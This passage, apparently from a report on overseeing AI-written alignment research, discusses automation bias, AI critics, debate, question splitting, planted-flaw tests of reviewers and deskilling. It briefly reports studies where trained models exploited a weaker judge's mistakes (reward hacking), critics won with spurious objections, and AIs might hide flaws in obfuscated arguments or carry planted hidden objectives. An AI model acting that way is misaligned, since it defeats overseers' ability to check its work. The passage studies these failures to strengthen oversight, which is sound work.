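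Despite this, the company merged nearly the same share of pull requests (91% before and 85% after), and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. One explanation is that quality held up, and He et al. offer some support for it. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. Human reviewers were also not simply approving AI-written changes, which received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

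The same figures could mean that people were missing more faults. A high merge rate doesn't indicate quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem. Suppose 4% of changes are seriously faulty and people notice half of them, so they reverse 2% of all changes. If the faulty share doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter of them, they still reverse 2%. He and his colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, since their measures would miss hidden defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain.

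Flat rates would be even less reassuring in alignment research. Faulty software often crashes or annoys a customer, so the company learns that something is wrong, but a mistaken conclusion about a model's honesty may produce no visible failure for years. To find out whether flat rates reflect good work or unnoticed errors, a laboratory would have to examine a random sample of approved papers in depth, or plant errors and count how many its reviewers find. He and colleagues also recommend setting targets for the depth of review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which work may skip human review. Without that decision, the size of the backlog determines which work goes unreviewed.

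### Automation bias

Reviewers who do look at a piece of work may still rely too much on the machine's account of it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, cites a standard definition that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice. A research reviewer would make an omission error by not looking for leaked test data because the agent's report mentions none, and a commission error by accepting the agent's mistaken explanation of a strange result.

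*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

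Expertise therefore helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no advice. The AI was also simulated, and rating an image is a narrower task than judging a research paper. There is also some evidence from reasoning tasks. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias while diagnosing with a language model, even when the model was wrong.

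Better agents could make this problem worse. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and at the end of a shift. A reviewer with a long queue of mostly sound papers meets at least the first two conditions and has little reason to expect the rare flawed one.

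Adding a second reviewer may not help much. *Check the box!* summarises flight simulations in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants did better when they were responsible for overall performance or the accuracy of decisions, and when instructors told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. Research review differs from flying, but these results suggest making one named person responsible for specific checks, such as tracing the main result back to the logs, rather than collecting another signature on the finished paper.

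## Using other AI systems to help with the review

Reviewers can also ask other AI systems to examine a paper, which is the idea behind scalable oversight. An AI critic can list the paper's flaws, two AIs can debate it in front of a person, or an AI can break a hard question about it into easier ones. Busy reviewers may rely too much on any of these methods, so each is worth using only if people judge papers better with it than without it.

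The honesty test in the earlier example caught 90% of a small model's lies about history, and the agent concluded that the test would also work on the laboratory's next model. The agent skipped the control trained on truthful answers. The reviewer suspects the conclusion is too strong but has many other papers to read.

### An AI critic that lists flaws

The reviewer gives the critic the paper, the code and the logs. The critic quotes each passage it objects to and explains what is wrong with it. For example, it might quote the description of the training data and object that a lie about a battle may look nothing like a lie about the model's own plans. The reviewer then checks each objection and decides whether it is serious.

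*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) was an early test of this method on computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to the programs and tried to choose ones that an existing critic would sometimes miss. The trained critic caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred AI reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

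Contractors who started from the critic's list wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone. Their reviews were no more complete than the critic's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors mainly filtered the list, often deleting comments and less often adding new ones. The programs were short, and the researchers did not test bugs spread over many lines, though such bugs are more like the flaws in a long research project.

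The best recent evidence on AI review of research papers comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. In their study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI agents that could read each paper, its supplementary files and its code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

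| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people had no limit. Kim and colleagues consider this a stricter standard for the AI, but it may also have raised the AI averages by making the agents leave out weaker points. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how much it mattered.

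False criticisms are common enough to affect most reviews. If 86% of criticisms are correct and the errors are independent, a review with five criticisms has about a 53% chance of containing at least one false one. A reviewer who passes on every criticism will sometimes ask the authors to fix problems that do not exist, and treating every objection as fatal will lead to rejecting sound work.

### Errors that AI critics miss

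*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) measured what AI reviewers miss by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of the researchers' advance registration and their statement that they had reported every measure. Without these, the researchers could have tried many measures and published only the ones that worked, but no system raised this possibility. AI critics can notice some omissions, as when one agent in Kim and colleagues' study objected that a paper on molecular simulation described no safeguard against a known numerical failure. But even a few undetected omissions could undermine a safety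 assessment.

GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, to find 71 planted errors. Nobody checked whether the other comments were right, and the original papers may have had real flaws. An AI judge matched the comments to the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions by hand. He also doesn't know how closely his planted errors resemble natural ones. Still, he reports that a University of Chicago group used the same method across eight subject areas and that its best system found a similar share of the planted errors, 71.6%.

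These figures are not acceptance rates, because a critic that misses one error may still reject the paper for another. The study of 117 AI-written papers provides more direct evidence. Its reviewer that saw only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's flawed papers about as highly as human submissions. An AI's overall score can therefore be much less useful than its specific objections.

People who receive AI reviews may like them anyway. AAAI, a large AI conference, produced an AI review for every main submission in its 2026 round. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analyses 5,834 survey responses and finds that people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the AI misread some equations and tables and had difficulty ranking problems by importance, as the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluation did. A survey can't measure how many serious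 flaws both the AI and its readers missed.

### A debate before a human judge

In a debate, two copies of a strong model take opposite sides. One argues that the honesty test will work on the next model, and the other argues that the paper does not show this. They reply to each other over several rounds, and the reviewer then decides who is right. If the second debater points out that the small model lied only about history, the first has to explain why this doesn't matter, and the reviewer can focus on that disagreement instead of reading every file. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

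Early evidence was encouraging. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about a text that the judges could not see. The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive advisers made them less accurate in "consultancy", where a single AI argues for one answer that may be false.

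These debates may help partly because the debaters tell the judge facts from the hidden text. Earlier studies found mixed results when judges and debaters had the same information. A research reviewer is between these two cases, with access to the files but not enough time to read them all.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people who already had beliefs about the topic. It collected 507 human judgements across five conditions. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. About half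 the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so more than 40% still chose the false statement. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, but the judges became more confident. The debate group's low starting point may explain part of its gain, because judges who guessed again would have moved towards 50%.

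Judges who were more confident after reading a debate were right more often. Among all judges who read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Combining independent votes also helped, and accuracy reached 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Group discussion did not improve accuracy. A laboratory could therefore collect separate verdicts before its reviewers talk to each other, though the judges in this study were ordinary participants assessing simple factual claims that the researchers had not asked subject experts to verify.

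AI judges benefited less reliably. Without any instilled beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. These models probably already knew many of the answers, so debate could add little.

The gap in ability between the AI and its overseer also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best when all four were compared at the same gap, but success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger.

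### Training critics to win

Developers could also use debate to train agents, to try to avoid the main danger of training for approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged its solutions. The judge did not know the right answers, but the researchers did, so they could see when it was wrong.

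When the judge worked alone, its approval of the solutions kept rising while their accuracy eventually fell. The stronger model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The disputed 2024 study claimed to find the same pattern with human evaluators instead of an AI judge.

In the debate version, the model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained directly on correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the last two figures.

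The gain of two percentage points is small. It is more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a laboratory without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also had an incentive to criticise correct solutions. In preliminary runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated flaws. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

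A person reviewing the honesty paper could face the same problem. An AI critic rewarded whenever reviewers reject a paper would learn which objections sound fatal. To discourage this, developers could reward it only for flaws that someone later confirms, but this works reliably only for flaws that people are able to check.

### Splitting a large question into smaller ones

The reviewer's question is whether the test will catch lies in the next model. An AI could split this into four smaller questions:

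- Do the logs show that the test caught 90% of the small model's lies?
- Did it detect the lies themselves, or only the effects of extra training?
- Do lies about history resemble lies about a model's intentions?
- Will the next model resemble the small one closely enough for the result to carry over?

The AI proposes an answer to each question with supporting evidence. The reviewer checks the answers and asks the AI to split any question that is still too hard. The reviewer then combines the answers into a judgement of the whole paper. In recursive reward modelling, a related proposal, people train AI assistants on the easier questions and then use them to evaluate work on harder ones.

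The experimental support comes mostly from tasks with clear right answers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Lightman and colleagues showing that training on feedback about each step of a mathematical argument could work better than training on feedback about the final answer alone. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that evidence for such step-by-step checking comes mainly from mathematics and code. It warns that steps in open-ended work often have no agreed right answer, and considers it too early to rank this method against debate or recursive reward modelling.

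In the honesty example, a log or a new control experiment can settle the first two questions, but the last two still require judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about some of them. They still think splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though no one knows whether alignment questions can be split this way.

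Suppose a reviewer has a 95% chance of answering each of the first two questions correctly and a 70% chance for each of the last two. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all four right is 0.95² × 0.70², or about 44%. Splitting shows the reviewer where the uncertainty is, but doesn't remove it. If the AI had left out the second question, the reviewer could also have answered the other three correctly and never noticed the missing control. Combining the answers is harder when they rely on the same assumptions.

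### When nobody can locate the flaw

Debate and splitting both work best when someone can point to the faulty step. But an AI could support a false conclusion with an argument so long that its opponent can't find the error, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. An AI might write one by accident or on purpose.

Suppose a safety argument needs all 200 of its steps to be true, and each independently has a 99.5% chance. The chance that they are all true is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. An honest opponent should doubt the conclusion, but would almost certainly be wrong about any particular step it attacked. A judge who inspects a few steps will find them convincing and may decide that the opponent's doubts are unfounded.

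In reply, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true, so it can express doubt about the whole argument without naming the false step. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

This changes what an honest opponent has to do, but the method's guarantees hold only under certain conditions. Roughly, a good argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not change its conclusion. The 200-step argument fails this requirement badly. If the estimator raised each probability from 99.5% to 99.9%, the chance that every step is true would rise from 37% to 82%, and few people could say which estimate was right. The result is theoretical, and a laboratory would still need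 to find out whether its own safety arguments are stable enough.

For the honesty paper, a reviewer could require a short argument that depends on a few claims people can test. Although this would exclude some long but correct arguments, the reviewer would know which claims the approval depended on.

### When the author and the critic make the same mistakes

An AI critic adds little if it overlooks the same flaws as the AI that wrote the paper. Kim and colleagues measured how similar AI reviewers are by comparing each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point about the same thing in 21% of these pairs, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers.

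This comparison exaggerates the difference because AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and human reviews about nine. If two reviews made the same four criticisms, 4 of the 16 possible pairs of criticisms would match (25%), but if they made the same nine, only 9 of 81 would (11%). A rough adjustment for length reduces the ratio from about seven to one to about three to one. Some of the remaining overlap may be harmless, since two good reviewers should both notice an obvious flaw.

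The errors that reviewers miss matter more than the points they share. In Litvak's experiment, the other systems together found 22 of the 29 errors that the best system missed, but none found the other seven. Running the same general model three times revealed no additional errors, so a laboratory would probably learn more from a different developer's model than from asking the same one again.

Neither study tested AI critics on AI-written papers, so neither measured whether an AI author and an AI critic fail on the same cases. The shadow evaluation is somewhat encouraging because the agents' AI reviewers anticipated many of the human graders' objections.

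Carro and colleagues found that discussion among copies of one model can make errors worse. They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing beliefs and had them discuss a debate in groups of three. When only one judge in a group had the correct answer, it gave that answer up 25.8% of the time. When only one had the wrong answer, it switched to the correct one just 17.7% of the time. Forcing the groups to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In groups of seven that mixed models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers instilled the false beliefs through instructions, so the results may differ for natural blind spots. Even so, reviewers should not count agreement among copies as several independent approvals.

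### Trusting a skill to carry over

A laboratory could try to avoid these problems by training agents on tasks people can check and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks they can't. An agent might practise finding planted errors, for example, and then judge whether a new honesty test applies to a more capable model.

Some skills carry over from one kind of task to another. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic mainly on code, then gave it ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave substantially lower ratings to only 6% of answers that had been called flawless. The figures are not directly comparable, because the critic had selected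 the first group and its arguments may have influenced the raters, but they suggest that training on code helped the critic show people faults in other kinds of answers.

The researchers could measure this because people could judge the answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on a hard-to-supervise task, nobody can directly confirm that a skill has carried over, because people lack the judgement needed to check. They suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how training generalises to predict the result, or use scalable oversight to evaluate the hard task. With the second option, the carried-over skill can be trusted only as far as the debate or splitting method used to test it.

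Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or on research that other people completed after the agent's training data ended. A laboratory could hide the known answers from the agent and its non-expert reviewers, then use them to mark the agent's work and the reviewers' judgements. The results would be much better evidence than success on ordinary coding tasks. However, results on problems that some expert has solved may not carry over to problems that no expert can judge.

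Carlsmith is more optimistic about crossing this gap. He thinks that if an AI is not scheming, behavioural tests, like the one with physics problems of rising difficulty, can be extremely powerful even without much understanding of the AI's internal workings. Google DeepMind's debate training would also have to carry over from mathematics to open-ended research.

### When AI help replaces the reviewer's judgement

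AI help improves a reviewer's judgement when it leads to evidence the reviewer can check. If an AI critic says that the honesty paper has no control trained on truthful answers, the reviewer can confirm this within minutes by searching the logs. The reviewer then has a reason to doubt the paper that doesn't depend on trusting the critic.

AI help replaces the reviewer's own judgement when the reviewer accepts an AI's conclusion without being able to test the reasons for it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy. In an earlier experiment with human advisers, many judges made mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Advisers in such experiments typically defend a false answer half the time, and a well-trained assistant should be wrong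 less often. But rare errors are easier to overlook, and a fluent explanation does not show the reviewer which answers are wrong.

It may help to have reviewers record their own verdicts before they see AI feedback. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 students would each complete a review and lock it. Some would then see AI feedback, while the others would continue alone for the same amount of time. The trial would measure whether the feedback helped students find major problems without adding false ones or leading them to abandon correct judgements. A laboratory could lock its reviewers' first verdicts in the same way and use them to track how often the AI feedback changed their minds.

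*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, although Anthropic's automated code reviewer is a simple kind of critic. Little is therefore known about how well reviewers would use debates or split questions under real deadlines.

On the honesty paper, AI help could settle whether the logs support the 90% figure and whether the missing control matters. It could also produce good arguments on both sides about whether lies about history resemble lies about a model's intentions. If the reviewer has no further evidence to decide between them, the review should record that question as unresolved.

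## Testing whether reviewers still catch flaws

To learn how often its reviewers miss errors, a laboratory needs papers whose errors it already knows. It can plant mistakes in sound papers and give them to reviewers who don't know which papers were altered. The share of planted flaws that the reviewers find is their catch rate. This rate also estimates the share of real flaws they find if both kinds are equally hard to spot, and meeting that condition is the main difficulty.

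### A test proposed for safety researchers

Ariel Gil, a technical research manager at Pivotal Research, drafted such a test for alignment in 2025, drawing on Wentworth's argument about slop. Early success in stopping agents from scheming or causing harm could make people complacent about whether the agents' research is correct. Gil calls the growing difficulty of catching subtle but critical errors in AI-written safety research the "discernment gap".

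The test appears in an appendix to a preprint mainly about governance, which suggests drawing a line shortly before hand-off. Organisers would give safety researchers faulty research, or a faulty model, without pointing out the faults, and see whether they noticed. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, Gil's 2026 post about the preprint, argues that if researchers miss fairly simple flaws, there is little reason to expect them to find complicated ones.

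A low score on simple flaws would suggest that reviewers also miss hard ones, but reviewers with a high score might still miss every hard flaw. The test could therefore show a laboratory that its reviewers are failing, but not that they are good enough.

There are no results because Gil has paused the project. Gil now thinks that the agenda "mostly doesn't work in its current form", though a similar one might, and doubts that the new term added much. People who heard an early pitch were more confident that the question was worth testing than that this design would answer it. Gil doesn't explain the design's problems in the post, but some are easy to imagine. Participants who suspect a test will read more carefully than usual. They might also dispute whether a planted flaw is really a flaw when it concerns an open question in alignment.

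Gil considers a 2025 blind audit by Marks and colleagues the most similar work. In it, several teams specialising in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) searched a model for an objective that other researchers had planted. As in Gil's proposal, the organisers knew the answer and the searchers did not. But the audit tested tools for examining a model. Reviewers of the honesty paper have to judge whether its conclusion goes further than its experiment, and a team that excelled in the audit could be poor at that.

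### How many planted errors medical reviewers find

Medical journals have tested their reviewers on a much larger scale. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each reviewer was due to receive the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors planted in it. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article critical of peer review, adds that the papers had already been accepted for publication before the researchers planted the errors, and that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one.

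On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70%. They most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, especially errors about a study's context.

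Adding reviewers helps less when some errors are much harder to find than others. If a reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each of the nine errors, three independent reviewers would together find 5.7 of them on average. Three errors might instead be easy to find, with a 70% chance each, and six hard, with an 8% chance each. One reviewer would then still find 2.58 on average, but three would together find only 4.2, because they would mostly find the same easy ones.

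Reviewers may judge a paper better than these counts suggest, since someone who has found two fatal errors has little reason to look for a third. An earlier report on the trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), shows that reviewers without training found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors in a paper in one round, yet 76% of them recommended rejection. But if a paper had only one major error, and reviewers were as likely to spot it as the average error in the trial, about three-quarters of them would miss the only reason to reject the paper.

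Training helped a little. Reviewers who attended a workshop found an average of 3.14 major errors afterwards, and those who studied a package by themselves found 2.96, but six months later the benefit was no longer apparent. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) also reports, with low confidence, a slight improvement, from 2.7 to 3.25 errors found out of nine. That figure comes from one trial with 418 reviewers, the same number as the smallest turnout in the BMJ experiment, so it is probably the same trial and not independent support.

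The trained groups also recommended rejection more often, in 92% and 84% of cases. Every test paper was badly flawed, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the higher rates could reflect either better judgement or greater harshness. A laboratory that tests its reviewers should therefore include unaltered papers and count how often reviewers reject them.

Reviewers of alignment research could catch more or less than 30% of flaws. Medicine has well-established rules for running a trial, so many planted errors are clear violations once someone points them out. Alignment has fewer such rules, which should make its flaws harder to recognise, but reviewers of AI research can often inspect the code and logs, which makes other flaws easier to find. The best AI system in Litvak's experiment caught a much larger share, but it reviewed different papers and made dozens of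 comments on each, so we can't tell from these figures whether AI reviews better than people.

### Fake threats in airport luggage

A special test with many planted flaws may overstate how well reviewers do in their daily work, where serious flaws could be rare. People searching images miss more targets when the targets become rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Showing searchers which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't reduce the effect, and forcing them to wait before answering didn't remove it. The evidence on adding a second searcher is mixed.

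Airports test security officers during normal work with threat image projection, software that adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. An officer who spots the threat learns immediately that it was fake. Supervisors use the results to monitor individual officers, and those whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take further training. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require the system, but that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make it less effective.

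Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. They had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes. In the ordinary round, 10% of 250 displays contained a T, and students received no feedback. In another round, about half the students also saw 50 extra displays mixed in with the ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T, which the program circled after the student answered. This raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%.

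The students found more Ts in the ordinary displays during this round, and false alarms remained rare. A block of extra displays in the middle of the session, half of them with a T, worked about as well for the other students. A later experiment suggested that the extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone didn't explain the improvement.

However, the benefit was narrow. When people had to look for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. Eye tracking showed that the extra displays drew people's attention towards shapes like the frequent target, but did not make them inspect more of the display. The match doesn't have to be exact, since planted guns and knives helped people find different guns and knives in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues.

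A laboratory could copy the airports by adding papers with planted flaws to its reviewers' normal queue. If two papers in 100 already have a serious flaw, adding eight of these raises the flawed share from 2% to about 9%. Nobody knows whether this would make reviewers more alert, since reading a paper is very different from searching for a letter. If it did, the letter experiments suggest that the laboratory should vary the flaws it plants. Reviewers who keep seeing leaked test data may get better at spotting leaks but no better at spotting a conclusion that the data don't support.

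The altered papers would measure how well reviewers perform under real working conditions, even if they didn't make reviewers more attentive. However, colleagues could build on a fake result, a risk airports don't face because their fake guns exist only on a screen. Someone outside the review team would have to keep a list of the altered papers and withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer had given a verdict.

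### Tests with real mistakes

Planted flaws can look artificial. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents tasks with known answers, which would avoid this problem. When only experts can grade the work, reviewers with less expertise could be tested on it. For example, programmers with little statistical training could review an agent's data analysis, first alone and then with an AI critic or a debate, and statisticians could mark their verdicts. The programmers would be in a similar position to experts reviewing work beyond their own ability. If a method of AI help didn't improve the programmers' verdicts, a laboratory would have little reason to rely on it for harder work.

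Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research that people finished after the model's training data ended. They would give agents the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a project and compare how well agents and people continue it. They would also have non-experts work with agents on problems that have already been solved, varying the team structure and review method to see which arrangements most often reach the right result.

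The same projects could test reviewers, who would judge an agent's attempt without knowing how the original research ended. The original authors could grade those judgements, much as they graded the agents' papers in the shadow evaluation. The errors would be the agent's own, so nobody would have to guess what a realistic mistake looks like. But a published result isn't always correct, and reviewers who follow the field may already have read it.

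New models also leave fewer suitable projects, because their training data usually extend to a later date. Bowkis and colleagues mention using weaker models with earlier cut-off dates for experiments on generalisation. That would provide more finished research to test on, but a reviewer who catches an old model's mistakes may not catch the mistakes of the agents that now write the laboratory's papers.

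### Estimating how many flaws remain

If a laboratory plants 20 flaws in a collection of AI-written papers and its reviewers find 14, their catch rate is 70%. With so few flaws, chance could easily have affected this figure, and a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 48% to 85%.

In the same papers, the reviewers also find 30 real flaws that nobody planted. If they catch real flaws at the same rate as planted ones, then

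real flaws remaining = real flaws found × (1 − catch rate) / catch rate.

At 70%, this gives 30 × 0.3 / 0.7, or about 13.

| Assumed catch rate | Real flaws in total | Real flaws still in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 62 | 32 |
| 70% | 43 | 13 |
| 85% | 35 | 5 |

The reviewers have therefore probably left between 5 and 32 real flaws in the papers. This range is somewhat too narrow because it treats the 30 real flaws they found as a fixed number, though chance affected that number too. Planting more flaws would narrow the uncertainty about the catch rate. If reviewers had found 70 of 100 planted flaws, the interval for the catch rate would be about 60% to 78%, and the estimate of remaining real flaws would be 8 to 20.

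Small tests are also poor at detecting decline. If reviewers found 14 of 20 planted flaws in one month and 10 of 20 the next, chance could easily explain the drop. The same rates over two consecutive six-month periods, 84 of 120 followed by 60 of 120, would be strong evidence that something had changed. A laboratory that planted 20 flaws a month might therefore need several months to notice that its reviewers were getting worse.

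An overall detection rate can hide which flaws the reviewers missed. If 15 of the 20 planted flaws were minor and five were fatal, the reviewers might have found 13 of the minor ones (87%) but only one of the fatal ones (20%), which matter far more. The laboratory should classify the flaws by severity before the test, so that nobody can decide afterwards that the missed ones were unimportant.

### Flaws that nobody thinks to plant

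The estimate of 13 is probably too optimistic, because people can plant only the flaws they can imagine. These are likely to be flaws that reviewers already know to look for, such as missing controls or test data that leaked into training.

The papers might actually contain 60 flaws, of which 40 resemble the planted ones and 20 are of a kind that nobody considered. If reviewers catch 70% of the familiar flaws and 10% of the unfamiliar ones, they find 28 and 2. The laboratory sees the same evidence as before, with 30 real flaws found and a 70% catch rate on planted ones, so it again estimates that 13 remain, when 30 actually do. Planting more flaws of the familiar kinds would make the laboratory more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

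Training for approval could widen this gap, because it removes mostly the real flaws that reviewers catch and doesn't affect the planted ones. Reviewers could keep catching 70% of planted flaws every year while catching a shrinking share of real ones.

One partial remedy is to have an AI plant the flaws. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with help from other agents, tries to find them. The organisers would record which errors the second team missed, how serious they were, and which ways of reviewing caught the most. An agent might think of flaws that people wouldn't, and the organisers could use a record of its changes to locate them. But it might choose flaws that the reviewing agents find easily, especially if they are copies of the same model.

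Whoever plants a flaw has to know that the altered version is wrong. This is easy when the flaw is a missing control or a changed number. It is much harder for the claim that an honesty test will work on the laboratory's next model, because nobody knows whether the original claim was right. A laboratory can report a separate catch rate for each kind of flaw, but it would have no rate to report for judgements like this one.

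## Keeping reviewers able to judge

Reviewers who catch 70% of planted flaws today may catch fewer in a few years, perhaps partly because of the agents they supervise. When AI does the work, people practise less, so their skill may fade and they may miss errors they would once have noticed. Researchers have measured parts of this process in doctors, programmers, school pupils and paid volunteers, but apparently never in people who review AI research.

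Even a modest loss of reviewers' ability would matter. A study of Polish doctors found that they came to detect growths about a fifth less often. If reviewers' catch rate fell by a similar proportion, from 70% to 55%, they would miss 45 flaws in every 100 instead of 30.

### Experienced doctors before and after AI

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) covers 19 endoscopists at four centres that had started using software to mark possible growths on the screen. These doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. *The Hospitalist* reports that each of the 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

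The researchers counted only examinations done without AI. According to the summary in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This design can't show that AI caused the drop. Detection may have been falling already, or it may vary with the season or the mix of patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the link with AI remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex, but other differences could still have contributed to the drop. *Brainrot* (2026), a position paper on deskilling, mentions that the centres assigned colonoscopies to AI or no AI at random. This randomised which examinations used AI but not which doctors had been exposed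 to it, so the before-and-after comparison was still not randomised.

The drop was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. This surprised the researchers, but chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because a centre that does unusually well in one period will probably be closer to its normal rate in the next. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

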